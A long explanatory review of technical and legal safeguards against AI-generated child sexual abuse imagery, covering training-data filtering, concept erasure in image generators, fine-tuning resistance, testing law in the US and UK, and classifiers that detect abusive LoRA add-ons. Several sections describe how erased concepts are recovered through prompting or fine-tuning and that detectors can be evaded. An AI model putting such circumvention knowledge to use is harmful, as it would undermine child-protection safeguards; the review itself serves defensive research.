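The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at generating images of playgrounds. LAION-Face contains only pictures with faces, and the faces in playground pictures mostly belong to children, so the filter probably removed most of those pictures. The filtered CC3M model did not have this problem, presumably because CC3M includes many pictures without people.

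Both filtered models could still draw mothers, in some cases more reliably than before, but the mothers looked older. The filtered LAION-Face model also drew women and mothers more often as paintings or other artwork than as photographs. The researchers noticed more head coverings among the mothers but did not measure this.

More precise filters changed the side effects without removing them. The researchers trained further models using filters that wrongly flagged far fewer pictures but detected slightly fewer children. With LAION-Face, the generated mothers no longer looked significantly older, and the generated women no longer looked more like artwork. But the new CC3M model was worse at generating playgrounds and produced more stylised mothers than the unfiltered one.

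These losses are modest, and a standard measure of overall picture quality did not reflect most of them. A larger dataset would probably reduce them, since more pictures of playgrounds would remain after filtering, but it would not necessarily correct the shift in how mothers look. If the filter removes most pictures of young mothers because they are often holding a child, the mothers in the remaining pictures will be older on average, whatever the size of the dataset.

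The test also does not measure the most obvious loss, which is the ability to illustrate a school textbook or a children's story. A model that really could not draw children would be useless for such work, and many developers would be reluctant to accept that.

### Two earlier filters

Developers had filtered image data before, with broader aims. In 2022, Nichol and colleagues trained a version of their image generator GLIDE on data without any people. According to Creţu and colleagues, Nichol's team could not get this version to draw a person for either harmful or harmless purposes.

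Removing all images of people from the training data has two advantages over removing only those of children. Software can recognise a person more easily than it can judge whether somebody is under 18. The filter also removes adults, from whom the model could otherwise work out what a child looks like. But most users would not want a generator that can't draw people. The experiment also tested only prompting, so it doesn't show that the filter would still work after fine-tuning.

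The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed pictures that a classifier had scored as highly likely to be sexual or otherwise unsuitable, but kept other pictures, including those of children. Researchers later found that the model could still produce sexually explicit pictures. Pictures that scored just below the threshold stayed in the data, and people disagree about what counts as sexual, so the classifier had no clear boundary to learn.

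Neither of the earlier filters was tested against AI-generated CSAM, but together with the later experiment they suggest a pattern. The filter that removed a broad, easily recognised category worked against prompting but had serious drawbacks. The two narrower filters left in enough pictures for the model to learn what the developers wanted to exclude.

### Why filtering worked better for a language model

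Filtering has worked much better for text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models after removing biology documents that might be relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training text.

The filtered models scored about the same as random guessing on the harder of two tests of this knowledge, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also recovered little of the knowledge when the researchers fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. However, the models could use the missing information when the researchers included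 it in the prompt.

The image filters were not obviously laxer, since they removed a much larger share of the data. There are better explanations for the difference.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. A model can learn a particular fact about a virus only from the few documents that state it. Rudeness has no single source, and other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to misuse afterwards. A child's appearance fits neither category exactly, but it resembles a tendency in that a model can piece it together from many sources, including pictures that the filter missed and pictures of adults.

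The two kinds of user also need different things from a model. Someone who asks for ten pictures can see at once which are right, so a model that succeeds one time in five is good enough, but someone who gets ten different answers to a factual question can't tell which to believe. A model that guesses at random among four answers has a 95% chance of being right at least once in 11 attempts. By the measure used for images, it would be about as capable as the filtered generators, even though it would be useless to someone who doesn't know the answer.

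Finally, the data needed to undo the filter is much easier to get for images, because ordinary pictures of children are widely available. The biology documents and test questions came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think the difficulty of collecting such text may be a real obstacle to fine-tuning.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. But the comparison rests on very few studies. The image and language experiments used different kinds of model, amounts of data and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues studied only text and only one subject. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists how filtering's effectiveness differs between kinds of harm as an open question.

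### What a child wearing glasses can stand for

The law rules out a test with the real concept, so Creţu and colleagues used glasses as a stand-in. They chose glasses because wearing them changes how a person looks, can make it harder to judge whether the person is a child, and raises no ethical concerns.

The filter was supposed to stop the models from generating images of children, but they still did. This half of the test did not depend on a stand-in, so the finding would hold regardless of what the children were wearing.

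The other half, the combination of a child with something else, relies on the analogy. Glasses are a small addition to a face, and a small model that can add them to a child may fail at a harder combination. CSAM is more complicated, and the researchers acknowledge that a model's ability to produce it may differ from its ability to produce a child with glasses. Most of their pictures showed faces and few showed bodies, so the test provides no evidence about pictures without a face or about particular poses.

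On the other hand, the researchers' models were much weaker than commercial ones. The researchers trained them on 2.3 million and 34 million pictures, while Stable Diffusion's developers drew on a dataset of billions. A stronger model would probably combine concepts better, so the small models may make misuse look harder than it is. The simple stand-in may make it look easier, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The figure of 12 attempts applies only to glasses and these models, and is not an estimate for CSAM.

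Creţu and colleagues suggest trying more complex stand-ins, though these would need larger models able to generate the combination. They also want to know which child images a filter most needs to catch. If a model learns almost nothing about children from a distant figure in a crowd, a filter could miss such pictures without much harm, and its recall on the remaining pictures would be a better measure of its value.

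An experiment can show that a filter fails, as this one did within a dozen attempts, but it could not prove that a filter works, even with an ideal stand-in. If none of the prompts had worked on the filtered models, the researchers would have learned only about those prompts, because nobody can try every possible prompt or every way of changing a model.

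## Experiments that remove a concept from a finished model

Filtering has to happen before training. If the developer finds the problem later, they can retrain the model from scratch or edit the existing one. Concept erasure is a form of editing that changes a finished model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Researchers have tested it on painters' styles, everyday objects, celebrities, logos and nudity. It often works well when a prompt names the concept, but it gives little protection against someone who can change the model.

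### Why edit instead of retraining

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, by Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), reports that training Stable Diffusion 2 on filtered data took 150,000 hours of graphics processor time. Their method edited an earlier version in 1,000 small training steps. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) reports a comparison in which the same method took 44 minutes and a faster one took two minutes.

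Retraining on filtered data was more expensive than editing the finished model, and it removed less nudity. Gandikota's team ran 4,703 prompts from a collection known to produce inappropriate images and used a nudity detector to count the pictures with exposed body parts. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796, the retrained version 2 produced 417, and the edited model produced 134. A stricter filter might have narrowed the gap, since version 2's developers had removed only the pictures their filter scored highest. But in *eval-unlearn*, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) also consider retraining on cleaned data often ineffective, because of concept fusion.

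Editing also suits models already trained on contaminated data. Most methods need only the name of the concept, so anyone with an open-weight model can apply them without its training data or its developer's help.

### Training a model away from a concept

Mansi's team sorts the published methods into three groups. Some fine-tune the model against the concept, some calculate new weights directly, and some leave the weights unchanged and steer each image as the model generates it.

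The method from 2023 is a fine-tuning method, and researchers still use it as a yardstick, for example in *FlowErase-RL* (2026). It relies on the way an image generator estimates the noise in an unfinished picture. Call the unfinished picture *x* and the concept *c*. The original model can estimate the noise without a prompt, which gives *e*(*x*), or with a prompt naming the concept, which gives *e*(*x*, *c*). When somebody prompts the edited model with *c*, it should instead give the estimate

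*e*(*x*) − *k*[*e*(*x*, *c*) − *e*(*x*)].

The difference in square brackets is the change the prompt makes to the estimate. Ordinary generation adds a large multiple of this difference to pull the picture towards the prompt. The formula subtracts it, which pushes the picture away from the prompt, and the number *k* sets how strongly.

Suppose the concept is the style of Van Gogh. Software keeps a frozen copy of the original model and edits a second copy as follows:

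1. The copy under edit starts a picture from the prompt "Van Gogh" and stops partway, which gives *x*.
2. The frozen copy estimates the noise in *x* twice, with and without the painter's name.
3. Software subtracts one estimate from the other. When Gandikota and colleagues turned such differences into images, they could see the patterns of the style in them.
4. Software works out the target from the formula and adjusts the weights of the copy under edit, so that its estimate for "Van Gogh" moves a little closer to the target.

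For a single value in the picture, the frozen copy might estimate 0.50 without the name and 0.58 with it, a difference of 0.08. Ordinary generation with a typical multiple of 7.5 would use 0.50 + 7.5 × 0.08 = 1.10. The erasure target subtracts *k* times the difference, which gives 0.50 − 0.08 = 0.42 if *k* is 1 and 0.50 − 3 × 0.08 = 0.26 if *k* is 3.

The formula comes from a statement about probabilities. If *P*(*x*) is the original model's probability of producing a finished picture *x*, and *P*(*c*|*x*) is the probability it implies that the picture shows the concept, the edited model should produce *x* with a probability proportional to

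*P*(*x*) / *P*(*c*|*x*)ᵏ.

The original model might be equally likely to produce two pictures, one with a 90% probability of being a Van Gogh and one with a 10% probability. With *k* at 1, the edited model should produce the first a ninth as often as the second. With *k* at 3, it should produce the first 1/729 as often. The ratio never reaches zero, so even a model that met this target perfectly would only make the concept rarer.

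The result also depends on which weights the software changes. The weights in the cross-attention layers link words in the prompt to parts of the picture. When Gandikota's team changed only these, Van Gogh's style disappeared from images whose prompts named him, and other painters' styles hardly changed. When they changed the other weights instead, traces of Van Gogh also vanished from images in other painters' styles. They preferred this broader edit for nudity, which a model may add even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

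### Direct edits and steering

Methods in the second family skip the training loop. They solve an equation for new cross-attention weights, so that the model responds to "Van Gogh" as it would to a harmless alternative, such as "painting", while its responses to a list of other words change as little as possible. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a version that edits the model in three seconds. This version then looks for other inputs that would still produce the concept and redirects those too, over several rounds.

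Steering applies similar arithmetic at each step of generation and leaves the weights unchanged. A company can add it to a hosted model and adjust it the same day, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave it out, as they can any other separate filter.

### Measuring what disappears

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasure or Erosion?* that a model that produced only black pictures would pass any test of erasure. Researchers therefore also measure damage by checking whether the edited model can still draw other things, especially similar ones, and whether its pictures still look good. The usual measure of picture quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures. A lower FID is better.

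Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one per model. Before editing, a classifier recognised the requested object in 78.2% of pictures. Afterwards, it recognised the erased object in 12.6%, but recognition of the other nine also fell, to 63.2%. Results varied widely by object. Erasing French horns reduced their recognition to 0.4%, but cut recognition of the other objects from 75.8% to 49.4%. The classifier still recognised churches in 54.2% of pictures after their erasure, because the model had sometimes learned only to leave out features such as crosses.

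A larger *k* removes more of the concept and does more damage:

| Strength *k* | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

*Obliviate* (2026) found the same trade-off in autoregressive image generators, which build a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise.

Komaei Koma's team compared 16 methods for removing nudity from the same model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used 200 prompts on which the unedited model always failed. They then rewrote each prompt without the nudity, so that "a naked man" became "a man", and measured how well the pictures matched the new wording. These are some of the results, with ESD standing for Gandikota's method and UCE for a direct edit:

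| Method | Prompts that no longer gave nudity | Loss of match on rewritten prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | none | 17.9 |
| SPM | 59% | 2.9% | 18.0 |
| ESD | 93% | 9.2% | 18.0 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 1.8% | 18.2 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 14.7% | 18.3 |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | 11.4% | 18.5 |
| ADV | 100% | 64.5% | 18.5 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 92.7% | 73.1 |

Six edited models reached 100%, and their losses on the rewritten prompts ranged from 11% to 93%. Much of this would not have shown up in FID scores. ADV's FID score hardly changed, although its pictures matched the rewritten prompts far less well. Edited models also had trouble with prompts unrelated to nudity, such as one for a green banana and a brown dog. Their scores for placing objects correctly relative to one another fell by 41% on average.

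A model that scores 100% on 200 prompts could also have a true failure rate as high as 1.83%, as in Ali's test of 200 photographs. By the measure that Creţu and colleagues used for filtered models, a user would need about 160 attempts at that rate for a 95% chance of success, compared with 42 at ESD's 7% failure rate. Both figures assume that attempts are independent and that users write prompts like those in the test. Both are far below the tens of millions of attempts in the earlier example of a safety target.

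Nudity is only one concept, and a method's results vary a great deal between concepts. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested five methods on 206 concepts. For everyday objects, the direct-editing method MACE did as follows:

| What the prompt asked for | Desired result | Unedited model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The erased object, by name | Object absent | 5.7% | 98.6% |
| The erased object, in a long description | Object absent | 23.2% | 70.5% |
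| An unrelated object | Object present | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| A similar object | Object present | 94.5% | 79.4% |

Erasing bicycles, for example, made the models worse at drawing motorbikes. The damage to artistic styles was greater. After Wei and colleagues used ESD to erase one style, a classifier recognised unrelated styles in 31% of pictures, down from 68%. This result is hard to reconcile with the small side effects in the 2023 study, which tested five modern artists or series with 13 human raters. The two studies measured style differently, but Wei's team covered 40 styles, so its result deserves more weight.

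Removing one concept also harms neighbouring concepts because they share weights. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) explains that no part of the weights is solely responsible for any one concept. For example, weights that help to draw a bicycle's wheels also help to draw a motorbike's. The paper's method looks for the concepts that an edit would harm most and protects them. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) compared methods on 33 concepts and six criteria, including speed and performance in several languages, and found that none was best on every criterion.

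### Deleted, or only harder to reach

People have often recovered erased concepts through prompting or further training. Gandikota's team had expected otherwise, writing in 2023 that nobody could circumvent their edit even with access to the weights, and that developers could therefore distribute edited models safely.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two possible effects of an edit. The edit may teach the model to avoid the concept, so that prompting with its name no longer produces it but most of the knowledge remains. Or it may destroy the knowledge, so that the model can hardly generate the concept from any input. Ordinary prompts don't reveal which has happened, because the model generates something else in both cases.

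The pictures an edited model produces in place of a removed concept can suggest whether it has lost the knowledge or only avoids the concept. As Lu's team strengthened the edits, models that avoided a concept tended to produce a variety of unrelated pictures, while models that had lost the knowledge tended to converge on one nearby substitute. The 2023 method and UCE mostly showed the avoidance pattern. Some other methods looked thorough in one test and superficial in another, so the distinction is a matter of degree.

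More thorough removal also did more damage to unrelated concepts. A classifier recognised these concepts in 75% of the pictures from the model edited with UCE, but in only 52% to 53% for two of the methods that removed most. One would expect this if concepts share weights. A developer therefore can't simply choose the most destructive method and keep a useful model.

Even real deletion would not be enough for an open-weight model, because somebody could teach it the concept again, as in the Sprigatito experiment. Avoidance might be good enough for a hosted model if no prompt bypassed it, but nobody can test every prompt.

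Kale and colleagues argue that a model trained on CSAM requires exact unlearning, a strict guarantee that the abuse images have no effect on its output. Retraining without those images provides that guarantee, but concept erasure doesn't, because it targets a general idea and not particular training pictures. An edited model may stop generating nudity while photographs of a real child's abuse still have some influence on its weights.

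### Erasing a combination

Most erasure research targets a single unwanted concept. CSAM combines two concepts that a model needs separately for lawful purposes. The model should still be able to draw children, and many users want it to draw adult nudes for art or medicine.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing "car" left the model able to draw a red car, while erasing "red car" made it worse at drawing a red bus. By analogy, erasing sexual content in general might leave some combinations intact, and erasing the combination of sexual content and children might damage innocent pictures of children.

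In *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried to remove combinations of concepts while keeping the individual concepts. For example, to prevent images of underage drinking, a model should still be able to draw children and wine, but not children drinking wine. Erasing only the phrase "children drinking wine" isn't enough, because boys drinking beer express the same theme. They therefore used one language model to list combinations with the same meaning and a second to check the list.

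They then fine-tuned the image generator so that its noise estimates moved away from the original model's for each listed combination but stayed close to them for "children" and "wine" separately. The method compares estimates only in the early steps of generation, which settle a picture's main content before later steps add detail. Nie and colleagues report that it erased combinations better than five earlier methods and did less harm to the separate concepts.

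That design is the most relevant to CSAM, but its developers could check whether it had worked by looking at pictures of children with wine. With CSAM, the law is an obstacle to such a check and possibly to the training itself. The 2023 method trains on unfinished pictures that the model makes from the concept's name, so a developer who entered CSAM as the concept would repeatedly make the model begin to generate it, which may be illegal.

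*One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) found that erasure works much better when training uses pictures of the unwanted concept as well as its name, because words alone describe it poorly. AI companies are generally not allowed to train on CSAM, so they have to use the weaker, text-based version or lawful substitutes.

The practical alternative is to erase all sexual content, which a developer can do and test with adult material. The nudity benchmarks are therefore the most useful evidence available, though they don't test combinations of concepts. Erasing sexual content also affects users with lawful reasons to generate nudes. As a direction for research, Kale and colleagues suggest finding the internal units that let a model combine adult content with children and weakening only those. They also warn that some concepts, such as children's medical imagery, are hard to separate.

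### Models that resist harmful fine-tuning

If further training can restore what an edit removed, a developer might try to make that training less effective. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an early example, IMMA, which changes the weights before release so that unauthorised fine-tuning works badly. Kale and colleagues cite related 2023 work by Henderson's team on "self-destructing" classifiers, which lose their abilities when somebody trains them for a forbidden task. Other researchers have since tried similar ideas on image generators.

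These methods typically simulate the attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the forbidden task. They measure how well the copy learns, then adjust the original weights so that the next attempt is less successful. They also check that the model can still do its ordinary tasks.

Kale and colleagues identify three gaps between this research and what child protection needs:

- **Two concepts at once.** A useful defence would let people fine-tune a model on pictures of children or on adult content, but obstruct training on both together. Hardly anyone has studied this.
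- **Lightweight fine-tuning.** Many hobbyists use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Most defences assume that the whole model changes.
- **Forbidden training data.** Rehearsing the attack usually requires examples of the task to be blocked, which here would be CSAM.

They ask for methods that need no access to the harmful material, and for partnerships with hotlines and police. They count resistance to fine-tuning among the most urgent of their 15 open problems, because most AI-generated abuse material currently comes from open models.

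Concept removal is still far from making open models secure. Creţu and colleagues note that adapting an image model usually takes less than an hour on a small graphics processor. By their standard, adapting a secure open-weight model should take as much computing time as training a new one, which for Stable Diffusion 2 would have meant 150,000 hours. A defence that turned one hour into a hundred would deter some people. But only one person needs to do the work and share the result, so a modest delay protects an open model much less than it would protect a single account on a hosted service.

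### Hosted models and copies already downloaded

The failures described so far matter less when the provider keeps the weights private. Users of a hosted model normally can't fine-tune it or switch off its steering, so they have to find a prompt that gets around the removal. The provider can watch for such prompts and edit the model again. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models, but they can inspect the data customers submit and refuse a job.

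Erasure can also supplement the screening of prompts and finished pictures. Suppose an edited model still produces the unwanted concept in 7% of attempts, as ESD did with nudity, and a classifier misses 10% of the resulting pictures. If the two kinds of failure are independent, 0.7% of attempts succeed. A user would need about 430 attempts for a 95% chance of success, compared with 42 against the edit alone, and the classifier would probably flag dozens of pictures along the way. The true benefit is probably smaller, because an unusual picture might get past both defences. Erasure is still worth using in a hosted service, though it can't guarantee that the concept stays blocked.

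An open-weight developer gets most of the benefit by editing the model before its first release. An edited version released later protects only the people who choose to download it. It still has some value, because many users don't want abuse imagery and would rather have a model that is less likely to produce it by accident. But it doesn't change the copies that people already have or the models that others have built from them. Each of the thousands of models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have needed its own edit.

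Websites that host models can remove the old versions and stop people from uploading them again. According to Kale and colleagues, some companies already check uploads against hash lists of models known to have been optimised for CSAM. These lists use cryptographic hashes, so they don't match a model that somebody has altered even slightly.

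## Tests the law does not allow, and what stands in for them

The most direct test of a safeguard against AI-generated CSAM would be to ask a protected model and an unprotected one for such images many times and count how often each produced one. Researchers have run this kind of experiment with nudity and with children wearing glasses. Almost nobody can legally run it with CSAM, because any such image a model produced would be illegal.

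Kale and colleagues set out who may do what, mainly from an American and Western point of view:

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have access to CSAM | No | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| Have access to its hashes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train software on it | No | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| Generate it | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the police can lawfully run the direct experiment, and they may lack the money or expertise for it. A hotline's analysts are well placed to judge a model's output, but they are not allowed to generate it. The table omits university researchers, who generally have no more rights than the public unless they work with a hotline or the police.

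### Why the bans exist, and the case for exceptions

Kale and colleagues want far more testing, yet they call the restrictions "ethical and necessary". One reason for them is that testing can harm victims. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, which also covers intimate images of adults made or shared without consent (NCII), argue that generating a new abuse image is itself a revictimisation. A tester who showed that a model could depict a known victim would therefore have inflicted on that person the harm the safeguard was meant to prevent.

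Somebody also has to look at the results, and a thorough test could produce thousands of images. Software can do some of the scoring, but a person has to check that it scores correctly. Mai and colleagues point out that viewing the images would still put researchers' health at risk even if they had a legal exemption.

A broad exemption could also become a loophole. An offender caught with generated images could claim to have been testing a model, and a court would have to work out the person's intentions afterwards. Even vetting testers in advance leaves some risk. The UK Home Office's November 2025 *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* considers the possibility of an authorised tester seriously breaching the safety conditions.

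The same memorandum argues for an exception because, without testing, developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail or whether a repair has worked. In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford makes a similar argument about generators that tens of millions of people use every day. She wants Congress to create a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from prosecution if they test their models responsibly. Newser reports that she compares the situation to computer security, where the US Justice Department did not protect good-faith researchers until 2022, after major Russian hacks.

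Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with her about the law but doubts that xAI is much interested in making Grok safer. A safe harbour would remove one reason not to test, but it wouldn't make a company run the tests or act on the results.

### The position in the United States

Intentionally generating CSAM is illegal in the United States, and the law makes no exception for testing a safeguard. Even an unsuccessful attempt is unlawful, according to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026).

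The law on wholly synthetic images is less clear. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that they are protected speech unless they are obscene or depict an identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene synthetic depictions. Whether a picture is obscene depends partly on community standards and on whether it has serious artistic or scientific value, so nobody can determine this from the image alone. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, concludes that the US Constitution protects some AI-generated CSAM but not all.

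This protection is of little use to a tester, who can't know before running a prompt whether the result will be obscene or resemble a real child. Developers therefore report that they either test harmless stand-ins or avoid such testing altogether. An industry guide, Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, recommends imitating how people really misuse a system, but only within legal limits. (Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail.)

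Mai and colleagues list no testing exemption in federal or state law. Arkansas seems to be an exception. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences*, a law signed there on 22 April 2025 bans possession of realistic computer-generated CSAM but exempts good-faith AI safety evaluations. The Arkansas bill defines "adversarial testing" to include red teaming. But a state can exempt people only from its own laws, so a company in Arkansas would still risk federal prosecution.

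OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks other states for a safe harbour for good-faith work to prevent CSAM, but this protection would have the same weakness. Two bills in Congress address related problems, though neither covers testing what a model can generate. One, from Senators Cornyn and Kim, concerns abuse images in training data. The other, described in Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025), would limit the liability of companies that store CSAM for the police. The Senate passed it in May 2026.

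### Britain's scheme for authorised testing

Britain has gone further, but its scheme is not yet running. Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June 2026. They let the government make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including making and possessing indecent images of children. The sections don't permit any tests without those regulations.

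The defence could cover testing whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create illegal material, and testing whether the technology can be used to create it, whatever its maker intended. Covering the second kind of test would allow the direct experiment on an ordinary image generator.

The government still has to write the regulations, consult ministers in Scotland and Northern Ireland where their powers are affected, and get both Houses of Parliament to approve the draft. It can then authorise individual organisations without a further vote. The regulations may impose conditions and fees, let the government withdraw an authorisation, and make breaches punishable by a fine.

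Mai and colleagues, some of whom work at the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote in November 2026 that the defence was not yet operational. Until it is, testers could still face prosecution if a test creates an illegal image, as a minister told the House of Lords in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). In *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025), the IWF expects the scheme to be open to designated bodies such as itself, AI developers and other child protection organisations. A British hotline could then run tests that Kale and colleagues' table rules out for hotlines.

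The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted for CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The official text still lists this offence as not in force. People acting to prevent or investigate crime will have a defence, but they will have to prove it in court. According to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the testing scheme could also let approved organisations hold such generators, which would give them more certainty.

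Germany also punishes generating, possessing and distributing CSAM, as *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) explains.

### What a proxy can establish

Most researchers work with proxy concepts. Some proxies represent only half of the problem, either adult nudity or ordinary pictures of children. A safeguard may handle each half well and still fail on the combination. Other proxies, such as a child wearing glasses, test a combination, but a harmless one.

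Mai and colleagues give two reasons why a result from a proxy experiment might not hold for CSAM. A model may represent the real material differently from the proxy in its weights, and offenders may adapt models in ways the experiments don't imitate. They want authorised organisations to repeat proxy experiments on real material under section 111 to find out which proxies are reliable.

A proxy is therefore good evidence about a mechanism, such as concept fusion, but it cannot supply the failure rate for CSAM.

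### Working through somebody who has access

A researcher can also ask an authorised body to do the part of a test that the researcher legally can't. In the simplest arrangement, a third party compares a dataset with its hash list, as in the LAION audit. This can prove that a particular abuse image is in the dataset, but it can't prove that the dataset contains none or show what a model trained on it can generate.

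Hash matching doesn't work on a finished model, because the weights contain no image files to compare. Mai and colleagues cite an experiment that tried to recover 350,000 of the most duplicated training pictures from a model and found near copies of only 109. Statistical tests of whether a model learned from a particular picture are not consistently reliable at the very low false positive rates a court would need, though they work better on small add-ons trained on few pictures. The investigator usually has to know which picture to test for, so these methods are least useful for abuse images that nobody has seen before.

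A company that trains a classifier on embeddings of confirmed CSAM can hold some back and measure how many the classifier recognises. But this measures recall only on the kind of material the company had already found. If hash matching found most of that material, recall on new images could be considerably lower. Engineers also can't look at the pictures the classifier missed to see what went wrong.

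Scoped access inside a hotline would give a better measurement. The hotline could run a developer's classifier on its own collection and return only the scores. It could also test several products on the same images and report separate results for photographs and AI-generated pictures. This would largely provide the common benchmark the field lacks, although a hotline's collection is not a random sample of what people share. The developer would still have to measure the false positive rate elsewhere, on lawful pictures.

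None of these arrangements tests whether an image generator is able to produce CSAM.

### Examining a model without making a picture

Websites that host models need a way to assess the LoRA add-ons people upload. Most have innocent purposes, but some people make them to produce CSAM. The hosting site CivitAI has reported hundreds of thousands of new add-ons in a single month. An add-on's description is a poor guide to its purpose. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) found detailed training records for only 21% of 63,288 add-ons from one large site.

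Suriyakumar and colleagues developed a method called Gaussian probing, which looks for signs of what an add-on learned:

1. Software attaches the add-on to its base model and feeds in random noise without a prompt.
2. The model removes noise step by step, as it would when making a picture. At each step, the software records the activity inside chosen layers.
3. The software averages these records over all the steps and many samples of noise, which gives one list of numbers for the add-on.
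4. A classifier compares this list with those of add-ons whose training is known.

The software never turns the result into a picture. The researchers also chose not to adjust the noise to improve detection, because doing so might have steered a model towards CSAM and counted as intent to generate it.

It is still unclear whether the method is legal. Mai and colleagues quote guidance from the US Justice Department that treats data convertible into an image as an image. A model that has finished removing noise may hold such data, even if nobody converts it. A company would want a clear answer before running the method on thousands of suspicious add-ons.

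Unlike most research in this field, the study included a test on the real thing. Authorised bodies held add-ons specialised for CSAM, and the researchers never possessed them or generated any images. For comparison, the team used about 1,000 harmless and adult add-ons from CivitAI. The classifier caught every CSAM add-on:

| Base model | CSAM add-ons tested | Caught | Highest miss rate consistent with the result |
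|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 18.5% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | 10.3% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4.9% |

The last column uses the same 95% confidence calculation as Ali's upper limit for false positives. It assumes that the add-ons were a random sample, which nobody outside the project can check. For security reasons, the researchers did not disclose where the add-ons came from or how they were verified. If one person made several of them, the classifier might have learned to recognise that person's habits, and the true miss rate could be higher still.

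The classifier wrongly flagged under 1% of the harmless add-ons for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.2% of those for FLUX. Security and computing limits allowed only four noise samples for FLUX, instead of 512. The classifier also flagged roughly 2 to 4% of the adult add-ons. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that some of the flagged adult add-ons may have been trained on CSAM.

Even with a 1% false-positive rate, most of a classifier's flags on a large site could be wrong. If 50 of 100,000 uploads were made to generate CSAM and the classifier caught all of them, it would also flag about 1,000 others, so only about one flag in 21 would be correct. A moderator can check a flagged photograph by looking at it, but is not legally allowed to check a flagged add-on by generating pictures with it. The site could examine the description and any sample pictures, refuse to host the file, or refer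 the most suspicious cases to the police. Like screening in hosted generators, the method is better suited to deciding what to block than whom to report.

The study also provides a rare check on how well adult pornography stands in for CSAM in testing. The researchers first compared Gaussian probing with a simpler method, based on the add-ons' raw weights, at telling harmless add-ons from adult ones. On datasets left out of the training, the simpler method did better for two of the three base models. On real CSAM add-ons it did much worse, scoring 0.68 to 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A team with only the proxy results might have chosen the wrong method. The reversal may be due more to the small number of CSAM add-ons than to any difference between CSAM and adult pornography, because the simpler method needs more examples.

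### Reading the weights alone

Africa and colleagues avoid running the model at all. An add-on changes a layer of the base model by adding a grid of numbers, Δ*W*, to its weights. In the simplest case,

Δ*W* = *γwa*ᵀ,

where *a* is the pattern in the layer's input that activates the add-on, *w* is what the add-on then contributes to the layer's output, and *γ* is the strength of the effect. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition recovers the direction of *w*, whatever the strength. The researchers combine these directions from several layers and train a classifier on them.

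They tested the idea on 300 add-ons trained on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults. On the same scale from guessing to perfect, the classifier scored 0.993 and Gaussian probing scored 0.967. The classifier made no confident mistakes on 627 add-ons unrelated to age. On a broader test with seven kinds of subject, Gaussian probing scored slightly higher than the classifier, at 0.986 against 0.976, and combining the methods raised the score to at least 0.993.

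This is strong evidence that what an add-on learned can be detected from its weights, but all of it comes from harmless proxies. The classifier would probably also label an add-on for illustrating children's books as "child". A site looking for abusive add-ons would need to detect sexual content as well, and Africa and colleagues did not test that combination. They also found two moderately effective ways to evade the classifier and withheld the details, so its accuracy against determined offenders is uncertain.

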